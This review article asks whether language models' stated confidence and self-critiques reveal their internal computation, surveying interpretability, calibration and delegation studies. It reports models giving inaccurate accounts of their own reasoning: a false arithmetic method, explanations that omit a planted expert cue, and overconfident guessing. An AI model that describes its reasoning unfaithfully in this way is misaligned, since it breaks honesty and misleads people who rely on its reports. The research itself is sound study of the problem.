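# Whether a language model's self-critique and stated confidence reveal its internal computation

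## What the assumption says and what would count as access

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next. After it answers, people often ask how sure it is, tell it to criticise its answer, or lead it through a list of checks. Many take the reply as a report of what happened inside the program when it produced the answer. Researchers have tested this assumption by comparing such replies with the facts, with outside readers' guesses, and with the computation itself. Most of the studies that examine the computation date from 2026 and used publicly downloadable models with 3 to 31 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

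Stated confidence is the number or phrase that a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. For example, the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a question and its own earlier answer, and asks for one of ten classes, from "No chance" (a probability of 0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), with no reasoning. Stated confidence can also be a hedging word such as "might" or a refusal to answer, and *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares both with numeric scores. Words must be converted to numbers before anyone can calculate with them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of converting "I am not very sure" to 0.3.

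Self-critique is text in which a model judges its own earlier answer and names errors in it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, used a simpler version. They gave a model its own answer to a trivia question, asked it to say whether the answer was correct with a single letter, Y or N, and then asked the trivia question again. This kind of revision, with no tools, labels or outside feedback, is called intrinsic self-correction. Structured verification replaces free critique with a fixed procedure. For example, the model might write separate questions that test the claims in its answer, and answer each of them before revising.

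Addition is an example of how far a reply of this sort can differ from the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. One approximates the sum, using a component that responds to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and feeds another component that represents a sum near 92. The other pathway computes only the last digit. Components for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a kind of lookup table, which yields a sum ending in 5. Together the two pathways give 95.

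The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, add the tens. They traced the 95 in that same conversation and found the same components at work as before. The model's explanation is partly right, since its step of adding 6 and 9 corresponds to the lookup of those digits. But the pathways the researchers describe don't carry a 1 into the tens column, and the explanation omits the rough estimate.

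Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide and developed its own strategies. Nothing in that training ensures that its explanations match those strategies.

The tracing method studies a more readable replacement model that only approximates the original, and Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore treat the traced pathways as hypotheses and test them by altering the original model. In one test, the model was completing the year in a journal citation, which used the same lookup table for 6 and 9. When the researchers swapped in the table for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that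 the table does what its label suggests, but the mismatch between reply and computation is still a single example in one model.

### How a model produces an answer

The program first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors it computes at each layer and token position are its activations. Gemma 3 27B, the Google model that Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied, has 62 layers, and the vector at each position holds 5,376 numbers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and another kind of operation works on each position separately.

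At the last position the model converts its vector into a probability for every token it could write next. It picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. The logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it wrote is that token's log-probability, and a common way to score a whole answer is to average over its n tokens:

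mean log-probability = (1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | everything before it)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, their log-probabilities are about −0.11 and −0.69, and the mean is −0.40. A mean closer to zero indicates that the model gave the answer's tokens higher probabilities on average. Anyone running the model can compute this score without asking it any further questions. Someone who sees only the text can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer appears, a measure called output consistency.

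Attention lets a token draw on the activations at every earlier position but not at later ones. When a model begins to write "90%" after its answer, it can therefore draw on the activations at the tokens of the question and the answer, so access is possible in principle. But a further pass through the network produces the explanation, and Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this pass uses the representation that drove the decision. It could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

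Kumaran and colleagues copied the model's answer into a new prompt before asking for a verdict. When a model is given its answer this way, it bases its verdict on new activations computed while rereading the answer, which may differ from the activations that produced it.

### Reading and changing activations

The linear probe is one of three methods that recur in the research. It is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from the model's activations, such as whether an answer is right. The researcher fits the probe on some examples and tests it on others. If it predicts well on the test examples, the activations contain information about that quantity in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

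Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Experimenters can get the vector by recording activations on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtracting one set from the other. They can also use steering to plant a state in a model and then ask the model about it.

Patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another. Kumaran and colleagues first overwrote the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, which removed the information about the answer. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer. If the model's ability to spot errors comes back, the restored activations were sufficient for it. To test whether a position is necessary, researchers overwrite only that position and see whether the ability disappears.

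A successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe reads, because the researcher trained the probe to find it. Activations carry a lot of information about the text, most of which is irrelevant to the next token. Eftekharizadeh warns against conflating four properties of a variable: it can be present in the activations, traceable to a few components, able to change the output when disturbed, and used by the model.

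Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert, and later asked the models to explain their choices. In one model, he could recover which option the expert had named almost perfectly from the activations (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Editing the activations along the recovered direction also shifted the explanation more than a random direction of matched geometry did, which many researchers would accept as proof that the model used this information in its explanation. He then fitted a direction the same way with scrambled labels, so that it held no information about the option. That direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the shift came from disturbing the model in that general region. A fourth model, tested later, did pass this control on one measure, though the edits being compared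 differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that use is "not established", since the information might affect the explanation by a route he did not test.

### The assumption in four steps

The belief that a self-report reveals internal computation bundles together four claims:

1. An internal signal exists. The activations differ in some regular way between, say, right answers and wrong ones.
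2. The signal concerns the answer or how the model made it, and not merely the question.
3. The signal causes the words of the report.
4. The words convey the signal without much loss.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A signal may track only how obscure the question is. A signal about the answer may be present in the activations without affecting what the model writes next. And a signal that does affect the words may still be impossible to recover from them, if the model calls every answer, from shaky to certain, "highly likely".

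The claims also require different evidence. A probe can show that a signal exists. To show that the signal concerns the answer, a researcher has to compare different answers to the same question, or otherwise rule out that the question alone explains the signal. Showing causation requires an intervention such as steering or patching. To measure how much information is lost in the words, a researcher can compare how well the words and the activations predict the same thing, such as whether the answer is right.

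*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) locates a confidence signal inside models and explains why it matters what that signal represents. A model's stated confidence might rest on an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which is what users want when they ask "how sure are you?", or it might only reflect how fluently the model produced the answer.

People may also want to know how a model got its answer, which no confidence signal could tell them. That is a separate question about the model's internals from whether the answer is right. A signal that tracks whether 95 is the correct sum need not contain anything about the rough magnitudes and last digits used to compute it. So a model could give a well-founded confidence in its sum and a false account of its method in the same reply. A critique that names a specific faulty step requires something closer to knowledge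 of the method.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives a general reason to expect a model's account of its computation to lose information. The paper is about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model computes with many components at once but writes one word at a time, and the paper relays the view that the written reasoning is at best a "selective and often lossy projection" of the computation. The same mismatch applies to a self-critique, and even more to a single confidence score.

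Researchers often have to assume that the whole chain holds. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses stated confidence as its main proxy for a model's internal belief and lists this as a limitation. Few alternatives were available for commercial models whose makers restrict access to log-probabilities and activations.

### Accuracy, grounding, privileged access and second-order signals

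A report is accurate if what it says about the model's internal state is true. Grounding adds a causal condition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes a definition in which the description must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description.

Whether a model has privileged access to its own states depends on whether anyone else could have given the same report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the term with the example of a hungry person, who has a relation to the hunger that no observer shares. For a language model, privileged access means using information about its own states that nobody could recover from the visible text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) requires the model's way of getting information about its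 own states to be more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

A second-order signal is an internal signal that evaluates an answer and is partly independent of the signal that produced it. Kumaran and colleagues take the idea from research on human and animal decisions. In a first-order system, one signal both selects the answer and sets the confidence. For a language model, that signal would be the log-probabilities, which determine the answer under greedy decoding. Such a system could still report that its best answer is weak, but the same signal could not lead it to prefer a different one. A second-order system evaluates the answer separately and can therefore reject the one it has already given. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise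 that the one they came up with is wrong.

Lindsey gives an example of how a self-description can be accurate without meeting the other criteria. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such programs). The description is not grounded if the model simply learned the sentence in training and did not inspect its own structure. It also doesn't require privileged access, because anyone who has read about language models could write the same thing, and it involves no second-order signal, because there is no answer to evaluate.

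Grounding is also possible without privileged access, and researchers disagree about whether to count it as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, 2025) defends a "lightweight" notion of introspection that requires only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes. Its test case is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. A model writes a sentence, looks at it, and judges whether its temperature was high or low. The temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the judgement, so the judgement is causally linked to the temperature.

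Song and colleagues object with the example of a patient who was asleep while someone took their temperature. On waking, the patient can read the thermometer and say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. Lindsey excludes such cases with a condition he calls internality, which requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through text the model has already written. The stricter view suits the practical question better, because a model's report about itself adds nothing for the user if another reader could get the same information from the text.

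Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set the strictest standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They argue that even privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a model does is a computation over its hidden activations. A model reads its own activations to classify the sentiment of a film review, and nobody calls that introspection. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector passes a threshold. Its reports could be accurate and grounded, and the information could not be inferred from the text, yet the rule would not be monitoring anything as a state of the model. Singh and colleagues require a state whose content is about another state. Lindsey similarly requires the model to represent the state internally as a state, and concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

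The philosophers' condition requires more than a second-order signal in the sense of Kumaran and colleagues, which must evaluate the answer but need not represent the process that produced it. Such an evaluation would be useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on the answer, whether or not it met that condition. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that two kinds of confidence can coexist in a model, with the gap between the scores of competing answers used to choose an answer and stated confidence reflecting broader uncertainty about it.

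### Where else a plausible report could come from

A model can state a sensible-looking confidence without using any information about its own answer, because it may be judging only how hard the question is. A model trained on a large share of the world's text could give high confidence on questions most people can answer, such as the capital of France, and low confidence on questions few people can, such as the name of a medieval bishop, regardless of what it answered. It would then give the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

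The model may also reread its own output, as an outsider would. Song and colleagues showed that this can mislead when they repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google. They varied the real setting from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence, or a sentence with neither adjective specified. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so the style requested in the prompt largely determined the reported temperature. Another way to detect a report that comes from rereading is to give a second reader the same text, since that reader should do equally well.

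The last rival explanation is that the model has learned a habit of sounding sure or unsure. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work suggesting that confidence scores mimic the language of the training text and do not reflect real uncertainty about the response. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* likewise warns that stated confidence may express a learned style of communication. If stated confidence were only a habit, it would hardly change from one question to the next. In practice the three sources can mix, and a model that habitually sounds confident but lowers its confidence slightly on hard questions would look to a casual user much like one with self-knowledge.

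Psychologists found the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it. In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight word pairs, memorising the words doubled the rate of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. When asked why they had said Tide, students answered that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

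Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause it. In one of their experiments, some students read an excerpt from a novel that included a certain passage, and others read the excerpt without it. The passage made no measurable difference to the emotional effect, but most of those who had read it reported that it did. The students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same pattern of effects, so the readers' reports contained nothing that the others could not guess. On this view, even a correct report doesn't prove access, because a person's theory may happen to fit the case. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, but add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Many psychologists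 replied over the next decade, and how widely the conclusion applies remained in dispute.

Eftekharizadeh's study with the invented expert has the same design as the stocking experiment. The sentence naming a wrong option raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, the explanation attributed the choice to the expert in at most 1.8 percent of cases, and in the fourth, in 6.4 percent. An explanation could draw on the cue without naming it, but readers could not have learned the main cause of the answer from an explanation that left it out. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) states the general worry that explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation behind the decision.

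Like people, a model may be able to report some of its internal states but not others. People can report that they are picturing a red bicycle, but not how they judge depth. In 2026 Anthropic presented evidence of a similar division in Claude, between a small set of internal patterns that plays a special role and the rest of its processing. If that is right, the addition pathways may belong to the part that a model cannot describe, and they would be weak evidence about whether it can report other kinds of states.

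### Two ways to score stated confidence

Most studies begin by comparing stated confidence with the share of answers that are right, and they use two measures that are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between the two. Its usual score, the expected calibration error or ECE, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

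ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

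Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. If it states 90% confidence every time, all the answers fall in one bin with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so the ECE is 0.30. The AUROC is 0.5 because all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. If the model states 60% every time instead, the ECE falls to zero and the AUROC stays at 0.5. Its calibration is then perfect, even though its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it states 90% for each right answer and 80% for each wrong one, its confidence separates them completely, but its calibration is the worst of the three.

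| Confidence on the 6 right answers | Confidence on the 4 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.38 | 1.0 |

Real models show milder splits of this kind. On 7,227 trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence was better calibrated than its log-probabilities, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.20. It was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76. Which signal is better depends on whether one wants confidence that matches accuracy on average or a way to pick out wrong answers.

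A model's stated confidence can also stay nearly constant. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, on images degraded in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across all 19 conditions. In one low-light condition, its average was 0.87 although only 22 percent of its answers were right. An internal confidence score for the same predictions separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, so the model had a usable signal of correctness that was not reflected in its stated confidence.

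A high AUROC for stated confidence would not by itself establish access. Someone who never saw the answers and rated only how hard the questions were would also score above 0.5 if the model tends to fail on the hard ones.

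## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The simplest test of stated confidence is to ask a model many questions, ask how sure it is of each answer, and check the answers against a key. Researchers don't need the model's activations, so they can run the test as easily on commercial models as on downloadable ones. The test shows how far a user can rely on the stated confidence, but not how the model produces it, because it only compares that confidence with whether the answers are correct.

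### The first studies, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured confidence from token probabilities instead of asking models to state a number. They gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions and read off the probability of each option letter. In the larger models, these probabilities matched accuracy well. In another test, they showed a model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true" as its confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, describes this match between token probabilities and accuracy as a rudimentary, implicit kind of self-knowledge, which a model could have without being able to put it into words.

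Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer to an arithmetic problem. The trained model stayed moderately well calibrated on types of problem it had not been trained on. However, the confidence it was trained to state was GPT-3's average accuracy on problems of the same type, which a model could learn to reproduce by recognising hard types of problem, without evaluating its own answer.

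Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models to state a probability with each answer, with no training beyond what the models had already received on human ratings of their replies. The stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' own token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* credits this result with making stated confidence the default in much later work on models that read images. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tried a range of prompts and sampling methods and found that the models were overconfident, with most stated scores between 80 and 100 percent. The two findings are compatible, because a stated probability can be too high and still be closer to the model's actual accuracy than an even higher token probability.

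Researchers now more often report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, in addition to calibration. With downloadable models, they can also compare the stated confidence with an internal score for the same answer. Models' self-assessment has not improved as fast as their other abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, though most predicted success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed, despite having more evidence of how the work was going.

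### Small models that nearly always sound sure

Small models' stated confidence often hardly varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In the paper's new experiment, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7 percent of 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2 percent right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

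Other signals from the same model did much better. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens, reached 0.701. A linear probe on the last layer at the answer's last token reached 0.805. So the activations held information about correctness that the stated confidence barely reflected.

Cacioli also sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions. The model got all ten right on 48 percent of the questions and all ten wrong on 36 percent. The number of right answers out of ten predicted almost perfectly whether the model would be right on a given attempt (an AUROC of 0.999 on the 1,000 test questions). A user could not compute that number without the answer key. But it shows that the model's success depended very little on chance, which makes the flatness of its stated confidence more striking.

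The stated confidence of the larger Gemma 3 27B scored higher on trivia, at 0.74. The model's size could plausibly explain the difference, but the two studies also differ in other ways.

In the study of small vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-2B had to pick the right name for a photographed dish from four options. The average probability of its answer tokens was a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence when it was mostly right, but not when it was mostly wrong. On clean photographs the AUROC was 0.92 for the token probabilities and 0.49 for the stated confidence, but the model got 99 of 100 right, so both figures depend on a single wrong answer. Under strong glare it made about 13 mistakes, and the AUROC was 0.91 for the token probabilities and 0.69 for the stated confidence. In the darkest photographs it made about 78 mistakes, by far the largest sample of errors, and the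 two signals were about equally poor, at 0.62 for the token probabilities and 0.68 for the stated confidence.

The other model in that study, SmolVLM, could not be included in the comparison. In a pilot with three prompts, the best prompt produced a usable number in only one of five attempts, and otherwise the model just named the dish. SmolVLM's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in all 19 conditions, though in several the margin of error included the chance level of 0.5. The study used a single prompt for each model, and its author acknowledges that the near-constant 0.90 from Qwen2-VL may come partly from the wording.

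### What training to reason changes

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to do this by imitating another model's written reasoning and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Both methods improved the calibration of stated confidence on reasoning-heavy tasks, and the gains built up from one training stage to the next.

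On factual questions, the same kinds of model replied "I don't know" much less often. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as weaker awareness of the limits of their knowledge, and link the loss to small models. The training may instead have made the models more willing to try to answer, without changing their awareness. Counting "I don't know" replies can't distinguish between these explanations.

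Zeng and colleagues also found that models tend to express higher confidence after shorter or less elaborate reasoning. That may be a sensible rule if easy problems take less work. But a reader with no access to the model could apply the same rule, because the length of the reasoning is visible in the text.

### Matching the model's own uncertainty

The studies above all compare stated confidence with an answer key. Researchers can also compare it with the model's own uncertainty, which they estimate from its log-probabilities or the consistency of its outputs. Stated confidence that matches this uncertainty is faithfully calibrated, whether or not the answers are right.

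A model's stated confidence can reflect its own uncertainty without matching its accuracy, or match its accuracy without reflecting its uncertainty. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, gives that date every time it is asked, and states 95 percent confidence. It reports its uncertainty faithfully, but its answer is wrong. Conversely, a model that states 60 percent confidence every time and gets 60 percent of its answers right is perfectly calibrated, but it states the same confidence whether it gives a particular answer in every sample or only one in ten.

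The goal of matching accuracy can also conflict with the goal of faithfully reporting token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found models whose stated confidence matched accuracy better than their token probabilities did. If those models had faithfully reported their token probabilities, users would have received worse calibrated numbers.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested faithful calibration for hedging phrases such as "I think" and "it is likely". Earlier studies had judged models by what people take such phrases to mean. Liu and Cohan set an easier standard, which requires only that a model use each phrase consistently. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was quite sure, the word would mislead new readers, but they could learn what it indicated.

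They measured the confidence behind a sentence by sampling K further answers to the same question and having another language model judge how many of them contradicted it:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ K)

The value of a phrase, for one model on one dataset, is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its value is 0.7. A statement with no hedge counted as a phrase of its own. Liu and Cohan checked how well these values predicted the confidence of new sentences, for 13 models and 11 datasets.

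The average error, depending on the model, was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different dataset. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. In ten of the 13 models, the value of a phrase tended to rise with the model's accuracy on the dataset, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.70. "I think" goes with a firmer answer on an easy set of questions than on a hard one, so a reader would have to relearn what the phrases mean for each subject.

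Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error on unfamiliar datasets, 0.12, but this is weaker evidence of a stable code than it seems. The values of its phrases had a spread of only about 8 percent of their average, so almost any guess near the average would have been roughly right.

Most models did rank the phrases in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that agreement came from the sentences without a hedge. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, whether the model hedges at all is informative, but which hedge it picks adds little. The models were also told to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and they may hedge differently without that instruction.

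Output consistency is an imperfect measure of whether stated confidence is faithful. A model might give the same answer in every sample and still, when evaluating that answer, represent it as probably wrong. Low stated confidence would then correctly reflect this second-order signal, but a measure based on consistency would mark it as unfaithful.

### Choices in place of words

Models have read a lot of human writing about being sure and unsure, so some researchers prefer tests in which imitating it doesn't help. Ackerman adapted one from experiments that let animals skip a trial when they are uncertain. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees 50 questions with its own answers and learns whether a simulated teammate got each one right, but not what the teammate answered. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. A model that can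 tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those on.

Each model had already answered every question outside the game. Ackerman correlated its success there with its choice to answer in the game, after controlling for visible features of the question such as topic, length and, for some questions, human difficulty ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model chose to answer exactly the questions it could get right. The highest correlation was 0.3, across four sets of questions and 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025. Many models had correlations reliably above zero on some sets, but few did on all four. Newer models tended to do better.

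A low correlation with correctness can arise because the internal signal is poor or because the model uses it poorly. Some of the models return token probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly (an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75). Ackerman therefore also correlated the choices with the model's uncertainty over the answer options, regardless of whether the answer was right. This correlation was nearly 0.5 for the best model, which suggests that a fair part of the weakness comes from the signal and that models make moderate use of it.

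The models also relied on how hard a question looked. Ackerman asked them what share of college-educated people would get each question right. That estimate, together with the other visible features, often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own record did. Some cues misled the models. Several delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on those.

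The practical gain was small. Only teams with Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored their better partner working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 8.6 points on a set of short factual ones.

Unlike a stated number, a choice test also depends on the model's threshold for acting. Some models hardly ever deferred, even to a teammate who had been right every time, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering for themselves. Ackerman suspects that training on human feedback gave them this tendency. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, separates this threshold from the models' signal of their own knowledge. Eight of 11 models gained accuracy by delegating on the science questions, but only two did on the short factual ones, partly because GPT-4o answered too often and two of the older Claude models passed too often.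 A correlation measure less sensitive to these habits showed most models using some signal of their own knowledge on every set of questions, but the correlation never exceeded 0.32.

In a second game, Ackerman tested whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question it had answered before, with its answer blanked out, and told it that the answer was wrong and that it should choose another. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In control runs, Ackerman instead told the model that its answer had been lost in transmission.

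Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have. They might also have succeeded without anticipating anything, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making their choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini gave results on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain.

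Testing a model's choices instead of its statements removes some of the influence of learned phrases, but not every outside source of information. In a 2026 conference presentation of the work, Ackerman concedes that the control for visible difficulty is incomplete and that training may have taught the models facts about what they know. For example, a model that has learned it is weak at organic chemistry can sensibly delegate a chemistry question without consulting any signal about that question.

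### How often frontier models guess

The most capable commercial models face a similar choice whenever they can decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many topics. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know by reporting a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model fails to answer correctly. The figures below come from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

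| Model | Reasoning effort | Guessing rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% | October 2026 |

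The guessing rates in this column don't reliably rank the models' self-knowledge, because they also depend on how sure a model has to be before it answers. Suppose two models have the same internal signal, but one answers whenever it has at least a 20 percent chance of being right and the other only above 80 percent. The first will guess far more often, although both are equally good at telling what they know. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero without any self-knowledge.

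The results for Google's two models show why the rate should be read alongside other figures. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of all the questions correctly and Argon 48 percent. Carbon's rate of 11 percent applies to the remaining 42 percent, so it gave wrong answers to about 5 percent of all questions and declined about 37 percent. Argon gave wrong answers to about 2 percent and declined about half. Carbon's higher score may reflect more knowledge, a lower threshold for answering, or both. If its threshold is lower, some of its extra right answers are to questions that Argon could have answered correctly but declined. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to make Argon answer the questions it declined and count the correct answers.

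A model that knows more can also guess more. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly, and it had the highest guessing rate in the table. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and people disagree about that. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test twice the weight of not guessing in its overall index of model ability, but a hospital would probably choose different weights.

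Even so, the low rates are informative when accuracy is high. Carbon answered more than half of the test correctly and avoided wrong answers on nearly nine in ten of the rest. Declining at random could not have produced both results, so something distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. It might be a signal about the particular answer, or only information about which topics are obscure.

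### What models believe about their own abilities

People also ask models about their general capabilities. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, did this with recent Anthropic and OpenAI models in December 2026 and describes the findings as quick experimental results. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which normally name the model), the models could identify which company's family they belonged to but not their size class or version.

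Variengien also had models estimate their own score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although they differ greatly in ability. Artificial Analysis, which uses a different index, puts Haiku 5.5 at 36 and Fable 5.2 above 60. Giving the models web access and coding tools, which let them test themselves, barely changed their estimates. When they did revise, it was mostly because they had worked out how recent their training data was and inferred that they must be a newer model.

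That inference is sensible, but an outsider who knew the same date could also make it. Variengien suggests that models' beliefs about themselves may come more from training text about earlier models than from their own behaviour. If so, a model would underestimate itself whenever it was better than the models described in that text. This is compatible with the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found, because they asked about success on particular tasks. A person can likewise think poorly of their education and still be too sure of each answer in a quiz.

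### Why a match does not prove access

Good calibration can come from a correction applied outside the model. The study of vision-language models tested a standard correction that rescales every confidence score by one fixed rule. Fitting the rule on clean photographs cut the ECE on clean photographs from 0.090 to 0.002, although the model had learned nothing about itself. On the darkest photographs, the same rule raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756 because it had been fitted to a level of accuracy that no longer held. Training can build a similar correction into a model's stated confidence, which would then look like self-knowledge as long as the questions resembled those in training.

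A high AUROC is harder to produce this way, because rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change the AUROC. But a model can still achieve a high AUROC by judging how difficult each question is, and Ackerman's results indicate that models do this a good deal.

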